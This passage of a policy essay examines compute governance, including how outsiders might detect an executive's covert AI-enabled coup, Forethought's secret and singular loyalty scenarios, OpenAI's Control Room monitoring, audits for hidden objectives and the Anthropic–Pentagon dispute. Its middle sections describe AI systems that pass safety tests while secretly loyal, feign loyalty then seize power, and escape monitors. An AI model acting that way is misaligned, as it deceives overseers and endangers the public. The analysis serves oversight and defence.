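Competition authorities can block mergers and forbid contracts that shut out rivals. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud, and gave investors access to sensitive technical and business information. An authority could ban such terms. But a company that grows by building more data centers than its rivals breaks no competition rule, and cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020 and got a ruling on remedies in 2025.

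Competition law can also obstruct safety agreements, because rivals who jointly agree to produce less normally count as a cartel. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that AI companies that want to slow down together have asked Congress for an antitrust bill. Sacks replied that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. A company acting alone could, but it would risk falling behind the others.

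Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, proposed treating cloud computing more like a railroad or a telephone network in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A cloud company would have to serve customers on equal terms, or might have to separate its cloud business from its AI business. Equal terms would stop it from charging rivals more or giving its own developers priority. They would not increase the supply of chips, so someone would still have to decide who waits during a shortage.

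A duty to serve everyone conflicts with a duty to turn away dangerous customers. Legislators could reconcile them by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring providers to give written reasons and a fast appeal to someone outside the company, and barring compliance staff from sharing what they learn with staff who build competing models. Proposals for customer checks usually focus on what providers must find out and report, and much less on protecting customers from their provider.

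### Taxes and public stakes

A tax on compute could fund much larger public computing programs. A tax of ten cents per H100-hour, or 5 percent of a $2 rental price, would raise about $1.5 billion a year from the chips OpenAI uses. That is enough to rent about 87,000 H100s around the clock, 23 times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. Applied to the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated were in operation in May, the same tax would pay for 800,000 H100s, nearly half the size of OpenAI's fleet.

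A flat tax doesn't change any company's share of the world's compute, and start-ups pay it too. Redistribution comes from how the government spends the money, or from higher rates on the largest fleets. If larger fleets were taxed at higher rates, inspectors would need to know who really owns each data center, because a large company could otherwise split its chips among subsidiaries to get the lower rate.

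Governments can also buy part of a company, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Such a stake spreads income, but managers keep control unless the shares carry votes. Voting shares give the government some of that control, but it then profits from the dominance of a company it is supposed to regulate.

### Rules that watch and rules that redistribute

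| Measure | What it does | Effect on who has compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Watches large developers | None directly |
| Customer check | Watches renters and can block them | None directly, but cloud companies learn about their rivals |
| Export control | Blocks sales to some countries | Shifts compute between countries, not from large companies to small ones at home |
| Training license | Blocks unlicensed developers | Favors companies that already qualify |
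| Equal-service duty | Redistributes access | Helps renters, leaves ownership alone |
| Public compute, especially if a tax pays for it | Redistributes compute | Gives researchers and start-ups more |

Compute governance, broadly defined, includes redistribution, which Sastry and colleagues place under allocation. But the safeguards that governments have come closest to adopting, such as thresholds, customer checks and export controls, fall under visibility and enforcement. These don't move compute to smaller companies, though they could support redistribution by showing who holds how much compute, which a progressive tax or a competition case would need to establish.

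SB 53 combines both approaches in one law, but its reporting duties are already in force, while CalCompute has yet to acquire a chip.

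## Can outsiders detect a company's covert bid for power by watching its compute?

Competition law and taxes can restrain a company that grows powerful in the open, but they would do little against an executive who secretly used AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the nonprofit research group Forethought, that very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

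Anyone who staged a coup in the past needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them could refuse or warn someone. A private army was even harder to hide, because building one took many people a long time. AI that surpasses the best human experts could do this work with the help of robots, and never refuse. The study is about systems far more capable than those of 2025, and some of its scenarios also assume that armed forces already use fully autonomous weapons.

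The danger of a coup remains whether or not alignment succeeds. Developers who can align a system to the public good can also align it to one person. If alignment fails, a system that only pretended to be loyal might help with a coup and later seize power for itself.

### Two routes to power

The first route uses a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. In the study's main example, a company's chief executive goes through these steps:

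1. The company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction from management. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management replies that these would slow the work.
2. The chief executive orders the systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. This may not break any law.
3. The new model helps to develop its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
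4. The successors behave perfectly in safety tests, so the government and the armed forces adopt them.
5. The chief executive gives the order, and the systems carry out a coup.

Forethought concedes that in 2025 a company could hardly have done this without anyone noticing. Researchers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude, and the training took a lot of skilled work. Once AI does that work, there may be no human witnesses. Detection methods will also improve, so detection will depend largely on whether auditors have AI as good as the company's and enough access to use it.

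Easy alignment could make secret loyalties harder to build into models and also harder to find. A company could train its models to refuse to help build them in, and the refusals would be reliable until someone with enough authority removed them. But inspecting a model's internal workings may be the best way to find a secret loyalty, and developers who had never had to worry about deceptive models might not have good tools for that.

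The second route is *exclusive access* to the strongest models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines *internal deployment* as making a system available only within the company that developed it. Companies usually deploy new models internally before releasing them. The report predicts that companies will keep their best models private for longer as AI gets better at AI research, because a company that uses its own model to build the next one can pull further ahead of its competitors.

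Access can also narrow inside the company. Managers might keep a dangerous model from most of the staff, while the chief executive demands a version without safeguards or monitoring, supposedly to get more done. The model might also replace the researchers who used to need access to it. The chief executive could then use the unrestricted version to break into military computers, design weapons or plan a political takeover, even if no model had a secret loyalty. A small force might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening.

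Precautions against misuse by outsiders can make this route easier. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave defenders a head start, but it also widened the gap between what its own leaders could do and what everyone else could. Forethought recommends sharing models like this with several trusted groups, including auditors, government institutes and representatives of all the main political parties. This would keep a hacking tool away from criminals without leaving one person in control of it.

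### How much compute would a plot need?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that is about 17,400 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, they perform

17,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

which adds up to 10^24 FLOP in 40 hours.

| What the plotter does | Compute needed | What that means for OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|
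| Runs a million agents at once | About 5.5 million chips | Three times the whole fleet |
| Trains a new frontier model | 10^26 FLOP | 10 percent for 17 days |
| Trains a smaller model | 10^24 FLOP | 1 percent for 40 hours |
| Runs 3,000 agents at once | About 16,000 chips | Just under 1 percent |
| Changes the loyalty of a finished model | About 2 × 10^20 FLOP | 1,000 chips for eight minutes |

The figures for agents assume that each agent uses five or six chips, the earlier rough estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra when it broke into a well-defended network. The last row assumes a model with 300 billion active parameters and 100 million tokens of training examples. Both numbers are guesses, and training a loyalty that could survive expert testing might take far more computation. But even a thousand times as much would occupy 1 percent of the fleet for only about seven hours.

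Someone would probably notice the two largest projects. A company that wanted to run a million agents would have to build or rent more data centers, which need permits and electricity. A company could train a new frontier model on chips it already had, but this would take up a tenth of them for 17 days, leaving fewer for customers and other researchers, who would want to know why. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so their suppliers have separate records of how many hours each chip ran. Google mostly uses its own chips, and no other company has such records for those.

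Even so, heavy compute use is weak evidence of a covert bid for power, because every leading developer trains large models and runs many agents for its own research. A supplier could see that Anthropic was using 100,000 chips for inference, but not whether the agents running on them were testing software or planning a coup.

Outsiders wouldn't be able to see the smaller projects. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for OpenAI's compute runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than 440,000 chips above the median, or 25 times the number of chips in the 1 percent example. A better estimate wouldn't help much, because the total is the same whatever the chips are doing. Electricity use isn't a much better clue, because 1 percent of OpenAI's chips draw about 19 of its 1,900 megawatts and would draw nearly as much on ordinary work.

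### What governments and the public can learn today

California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that directly cover AI developers' internal use of their own models. It requires the largest developers to explain in their safety plans how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, and to send a summary of any assessment of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. In that time, OpenAI's fleet could do the computation for more than 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

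A bigger problem is that the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Apart from help with weapons of mass destruction, the definition covers only models that act without meaningful human supervision or escape control. A model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive is supervised and under control, so an assessment could be honest and complete without mentioning that loyalty.

The EU's rules have a similar gap. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, under which they assess four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for meeting the European and Californian requirements, lists these as cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers following the code are also meant to look for other dangers to society, which could include a coup, but each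 company judges for itself what those dangers are. The Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

Outside auditors may soon learn more. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3, the companies agreed with the president's AI task force that each would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

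Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing these deadlines. Each company also hires its own auditor. An auditor who tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks has no particular reason to look for a hidden loyalty or to ask what the chief executive does with an unreleased model, unless the contract or the coming standards require it.

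### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The closest outside look at a leading developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), over 11 weeks a small team studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

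METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

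This makes a dangerous lead hard to spot by counting chips. If Anthropic kept progressing at twice the usual speed for a year and its competitors didn't, it would gain a year's worth of ordinary progress on them, and its compute would show little sign of it. Public models are also an incomplete guide. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

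METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made important redactions. But readers can't check the reasoning, and a company with something to hide could give the same explanation.

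Access to inside data still let outsiders challenge Anthropic's own account. The company had also shared a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, these outsiders were studying the speed of research at a company that had invited them in, and it would be much harder to find a secret loyalty that the chief executive wanted to hide.

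### How much the company can see

A company's own records are far more detailed than anything outsiders have. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, whether for training, testing or data processing. OpenAI can stop any of these jobs within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room, and the system blocks the job the next time it requests to run the model. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system blocks all the jobs it covers until it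 is working again.

OpenAI can identify a single job on its research machines, while the best public estimate of its total compute could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. An inspector with access to Control Room's records could check who started a job, which model it used and how long it ran.

But OpenAI built the system to stop models that misbehave, and OpenAI's managers decide who sees the records and which jobs the monitors treat as suspicious. A model that follows an executive's instructions might not trigger an alarm. The system may also miss the most important step, changing a model's behavior, because a developer can do this by training the model on a ready-made set of examples, and the model doesn't have to produce any output during the training.

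### What to combine with compute records

Compute records become more useful when auditors can compare them with other evidence. Forethought wants companies to disclose who uses their AI systems, for what purpose and with how much compute, sharing the full information with trusted outsiders and publishing a redacted version. It also recommends logging internal use and reviewing the logs later, because a single request may look harmless. A long series of requests from one executive's account to find weaknesses in military networks would be suspicious.

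An auditor could check the logs against the suppliers' bills. Running 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet for 40 hours takes about 700,000 chip-hours, worth $1.4 million at $2 each. If the logs omitted a job of that size, the auditor would know something was missing. To avoid this, the plotter would have to disguise the job as an ordinary one, which means inventing a purpose and leaving a false record that someone might later examine.

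The logs also have to be hard to alter. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that safety guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 call for tamper-proof records of everything its agents do in training, testing and internal use. Auditors would get enough access to verify the company's safety arguments. Any senior leader reviewing a training run could veto it, so a plotter among them could not approve one alone. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and can change them.

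None of this would reliably catch the smallest job in the table, which is changing a finished model's loyalty. That would take about 125 chip-hours, worth about $250, which is far too little to stand out in a bill. Someone has to examine the model itself to find the change.

One easy check is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all of a model's weights. If the company stores the fingerprint in several safe places right after training, anyone who recalculates it later can tell whether the weights have changed, but the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone built in during training.

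To detect a secret loyalty, auditors have to search the model for hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The experiment suggests that auditors with good access can find hidden goals, but nobody had used a more advanced AI to hide the goal from them. Forethought would also give auditors the training code and its full change history, since a secret loyalty might require unusual methods that leave traces there.

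Employees may notice a plot before any auditor does. They know which projects are unusual and who has asked for special access, and legal protection makes it safer for them to speak up. SB 53 protects some of them, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who happened to notice a strange training run might not qualify. Whistleblowing works only while a company has human employees who understand what its AI systems are doing. For that reason, Forethought wants people to keep control over separate stages of development even when AI could do everything.

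Stix and colleagues propose rules for the period before a model's release. A company would set levels of access to its internal models based on what each person's work requires. A dedicated team would monitor how people used the models, and an oversight board would decide whether to deploy them internally. Before internal use began, the company would give selected employees and government agencies a description of the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. It would also agree on emergency plans with the government.

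These rules address exclusive access well, because outsiders would know that a powerful model existed and who could use it. They might not need new legislation everywhere, since "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts that Stix and colleagues reviewed. But their report addresses its recommendations to the companies, and an oversight board can't do much about a chief executive who chooses its members.

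### Would a determined leader remove the checks?

An executive willing to overthrow a government would also switch off a log or fire an auditor. This objection is strongest against checks that exist only as company policy. These include OpenAI's guidelines, most of the Apollo proposals and, in practice, the White House accord.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but not all. A company can't change a contract with the government on its own, and other powerful people have reasons to defend the arrangements that give them a say. It's also harder to find an excuse for abolishing a safeguard that barely slows anyone's work, so it makes sense to develop efficient safeguards early.

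Many people who might seize power also wouldn't plan it years ahead. A chief executive may at first want only to work without interference, and later find that he alone controls the best model in the world. If the company has always logged his requests and shared its strongest models with outsiders, he may never have an easy opportunity to seize power. This part of the reply doesn't apply to someone who has planned a coup from the start.

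If that person removes a check, the removal itself has to raise the alarm. When a supplier sends an auditor the company's chip-hours every week, both would notice if the company told the supplier to stop. METR's agreement with Anthropic worked partly this way, since METR could announce that evidence was missing even when it couldn't say what the evidence was. Daily or weekly reports would work much better than quarterly summaries, especially if AI research keeps accelerating and a few months are enough to build a decisive lead.

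Someone must also be able to act on a warning. Auditors can resign and journalists can publish, but only a court or a government can force entry to a data center and shut down the machines.

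## How could control of compute keep a government in power?

A government that can shut down a plotter's data center can also shut down a critic's. If it controls who may use large amounts of compute, an elected leader might become very hard to remove without ever staging a coup. The process could begin with ordinary decisions about licenses and purchases:

1. After a crisis, the legislature lets an agency decide who may use large amounts of compute.
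2. The agency approves the leader's allies quickly, and delays or repeatedly inspects his opponents.
3. AI developers notice the difference and drop any terms of use that the leader dislikes.
4. The leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders first.
5. When he later breaks the law to stay in office, few people are left in a position to refuse.

The first two steps threaten AI developers more than newspapers or opposition parties. A newspaper that wants to run one of the largest open models on its own files needs about 13 H100s, which together cost about $26 an hour to rent. A license requirement for training runs of 10^26 FLOP would never affect it. But to catch small criminal groups, a government would have to lower the threshold until it covered customers like the newspaper, which would give officials more power over critics.

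### Singular loyalty

Forethought uses the term *singular loyalty* for AI systems that reliably obey one person or a small group at the head of an institution. It can be official policy, unlike a secret loyalty. A president might openly argue that military AI should obey the commander in chief, just as soldiers do.

Even dictators need willing soldiers and officials, and AI systems with singular loyalty would remove that check. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners tried to take power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days. Members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, which AI systems trained to obey the plotters would have done.

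Forethought describes how a democracy might end up with such systems. In one scenario, the armed forces buy robots to replace soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which takes priority. As a result, some of the robots will carry out an illegal order from the head of state. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and does little to check whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

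Forethought expects strong pressure to make government AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But even if alignment is easy, someone still has to decide whether these systems should obey the president or the law, and the president has a strong interest in that decision.

AI systems loyal only to a leader would also protect him from his own supporters. A dictator normally has to keep generals and party bosses content because they could remove him, but once AI can do their jobs, he can dismiss them.

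A rough calculation shows how much compute this might take. The US government has about 2 million civilian employees. An AI agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so about 480,000 agents could cover the same hours as 2 million people working 40 each. If each agent needs five or six chips, the earlier rough figure for difficult hacking, they would need

480,000 × 5.5 ≈ 2.6 million H100s,

about one and a half times as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Nobody could assemble that many unnoticed. But a leader doesn't have to replace the whole civil service. Taking over the work of 20,000 people in the posts where refusal matters most, such as prosecutors, auditors and election officials, would need about 26,000 chips, roughly one JUPITER. Limits on the government's total compute would therefore do little to prevent it.

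### What a US president can already do

No American law gives the president general control over who may use chips inside the country. Several laws give him part of it.

| Power | What it permits | Main limits | Use involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making companies accept defense orders and fill them first; allocating materials, services and facilities | Must serve national defense; most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them | Biden's 2023 order that developers report very large training runs; a threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
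| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking or regulating dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad | Trump's 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers |
| Export licensing (2018 law) | Requiring a license to send chips abroad | Doesn't cover ordinary sales between Americans at home | The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |
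| Supply-chain designation (two laws) | Excluding a supplier from certain government systems, including contractors' work on them | Needs a written finding; doesn't ban private sales | The 2026 designation of Anthropic |

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. Congress can vote to end an economic emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. The export law exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review, so a company that suspects political bias has little chance of proving it.

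The clearest use of government power over compute in 2026 was the November export rule, which applies to data centers abroad. At home, the Defense Production Act comes closest to giving a president control over compute. A president could order a cloud company to serve a military contract first, even if other customers lost access to chips. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without serious disruption. That finding would be easier to defend during a chip shortage.

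The act is less suited to making a company change its product. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, though a court might disagree.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government used some of these powers against a leading AI developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events in detail.

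American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The contract terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and couldn't see what the military asked Claude. The Pentagon did not treat the terms as a security risk at the time. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

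That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but wanted to keep these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

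Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so it had to sue in two courts.

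In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders before her in late March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that it had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views. The Pentagon had first argued that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government later dropped that argument. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin also found that the law in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

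The second designation remained in effect. On September 3 a Pentagon official confirmed that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25.

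The appeals case depended on a broader law from 2018, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the law applies even without a bad motive. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against sabotage into a way to coerce contractors. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

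The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The appeals judges accepted that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI. That is a plausible reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain the February orders, which also covered agencies with no military role and contractors' private business with Anthropic. Lin reviewed those orders, while the appeals court reviewed only the narrower exclusion. The breadth of the orders is good evidence that the government meant to punish the company.

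On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

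### Leverage without chips

In this contract dispute, the government used its power as a customer, and no official tried to limit Anthropic's chips directly. According to evidence that Lin accepted, restoring all the orders would cost Anthropic 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Hegseth's boycott could have indirectly reduced Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon and Google own most of the hardware that Anthropic uses, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, his announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI customers. Lin's ruling blocked the boycott, but the episode shows how a government could cut off a developer's compute without any law on compute.

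A licensing system would give officials more direct control over developers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers. A developer that lost its license to use large amounts of compute couldn't serve its other customers either. Even a freeze on new chips would greatly damage a developer. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so at that rate a company with 10 percent of it would have about 3 percent after a year without new chips. Amodei's own November plan would let the government block training or releases, a stronger power over developers than any the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

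Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI from the military. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Having several developers makes it harder for one executive to dominate, but a leader who wants obedient AI needs only one of them to agree to supply it.

Anthropic's two objections were that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' rights. Easy alignment could resolve the first, but it would make the second more serious, because a surveillance system would do exactly what officials asked.

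### Newsprint as a tool of pressure

Governments have used control of a physical input against critics before. In 1935 Mexico set up a state company, PIPSA, which imported newsprint and sold it to newspapers, often cheaply and on credit. PIPSA held a monopoly until about 1990, and one party governed Mexico throughout.

PIPSA seldom had to refuse anyone, because newspapers owed it money and an editor who offended the president had to worry that it might demand payment or delay the next delivery. It did sometimes withhold paper, as when it refused to supply *Proceso*, a critical magazine founded in 1976 by journalists who had been forced out of the daily *Excélsior*. They printed the magazine on paper from other sources. The government was also a major advertiser, and officials paid many reporters directly, so PIPSA alone can't explain why Mexican newspapers were so timid.

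India's experience shows that courts can limit a government's control over the press, but not always. In 1972 its Supreme Court struck down a newsprint policy that had limited newspapers to ten pages, ruling that it violated freedom of the press. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, officials cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi, so many papers couldn't print the news the next morning. Gandhi held an election in 1977 and lost.

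Compute resembles newsprint in that a government can punish a company by delaying its supplies, without banning the company. The company may give in early to avoid trouble. Outsiders then see no refusal or protest, so records of denied applications will understate the pressure. Data centers also depend on electricity, as the Delhi presses did.

The comparison with newsprint also fails because chips last for years, while a newspaper uses up its paper every day. Companies that own their chips can therefore hold out longer than those that rent if supply is cut off. A critic who wants to run an open model needs only a few chips, which are easier to find than paper for a national daily. AI developers are much more exposed because they have to keep adding hundreds of thousands of chips.

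### The case for a strong state

Weakening the government would leave the public exposed to AI companies. A state that can't inspect data centers has to trust developers' accounts of what they are doing, and it couldn't stop an executive who was secretly trying to take power. Although Forethought has fears about heads of state, it wants governments to supervise leading AI projects more closely and to build the expertise to do so.

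There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals case, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company whose product is embedded in military systems shouldn't also hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify trying to ruin the first one. The argument also depends on the officials giving the orders remaining accountable, and they wouldn't be if the government entrenched itself.

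Courts and elections still bind American presidents. Lin suspended the orders within about a month, and the government complied for more than five months before her final ruling. But judges defer to the executive on national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war.

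Court orders and election results also depend on the people who carry them out. Agencies restored Anthropic's access because officials and their lawyers accepted that they had to obey a judge. AI trained to put the president first might disobey the judge. Courts and elections are strong protection now, but they would weaken as such AI took over the work of government.

The case for a strong state supports letting the government inspect data centers and stop illegal projects. It gives much less support to letting the government choose who gets compute, which is the power a leader most needs to reward allies and withhold compute from opponents.

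### A single national project

A single national project would be the extreme case. The government would merge the leading developers or take control of them, and nobody else could train frontier models. This could prevent a race between companies and might better protect the weights from foreign spies. It would also end private executives' independent control of the strongest models.

But the project would make the government regulator, developer and customer at once, roles that were separate in the Anthropic dispute. There would be no outside company that could refuse the government's terms, or that had the money and legal standing to sue when officials punished it. While the project still employed scientists, they could object or resign individually.

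Outside auditors would also struggle to find hidden loyalties, because no one outside the project would have AI as good as its models. Secrecy would make the auditors' job even harder. The United States kept its atomic bomb project so secret that Vice President Harry Truman learned what it was only after President Roosevelt's death made him president.

Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely with one leading AI project than with several. It advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they go ahead. One of the best reasons to centralize is that competing companies might rush to build AI that nobody can control, but that reason largely disappears if alignment is easy. Theft and competition from foreign rivals would remain concerns, though better security rules for several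 developers could partly address them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, instead recommends spreading data centers and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. No single president could then cut off everyone's compute. Each host government would still have power over the data centers on its territory, and countries would have to trust one another not to use that power in a dispute.

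## What does China's system show about compute control in the hands of a state?

China's government approves public AI services and directs where much of the country's computing hardware goes. No independent court reviews its decisions and no opposition party can replace it, so China is a natural place to see what a state does with such powers. But it manages them through two separate systems. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, keeps registers of algorithms and AI services, largely to control what the public reads and sees. Other agencies, including the national planning commission, direct how data centers are built and used, to make the economy more productive. The CAC's rules set no compute threshold, and the computing programs don't involve checking what models produce.

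### Approval for public AI services

The registers grew out of 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks posts for a news feed, ranks search results or assigns orders to delivery drivers. A company must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explains that rules on synthetic media extended this duty in January 2023. Interim measures on generative AI extended it to chatbots that August.

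The interim measures apply only to models offered to the public in China. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use it internally without filing under the measures, while a start-up with a small public chatbot has to file. The chief executive in Forethought's coup scenario would not have to file until he released his model to the public.

Companies tell the CAC more than they tell the public. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the first 30 public filings with the registry's user manual. The public filings were usually a single page. The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, described an algorithm that adds up measures of popularity and multiplies them by an interaction rate, which an outsider could have guessed. Privately, companies have to list every training dataset and its source, disclose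 whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government gets the code. Officials might not have understood it anyway, since ByteDance employees reportedly had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

For generative AI, the tests are mostly about content. Developers must show how their product avoids 31 categories of risk, from age discrimination to "violating core socialist values", according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions,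 but no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics.

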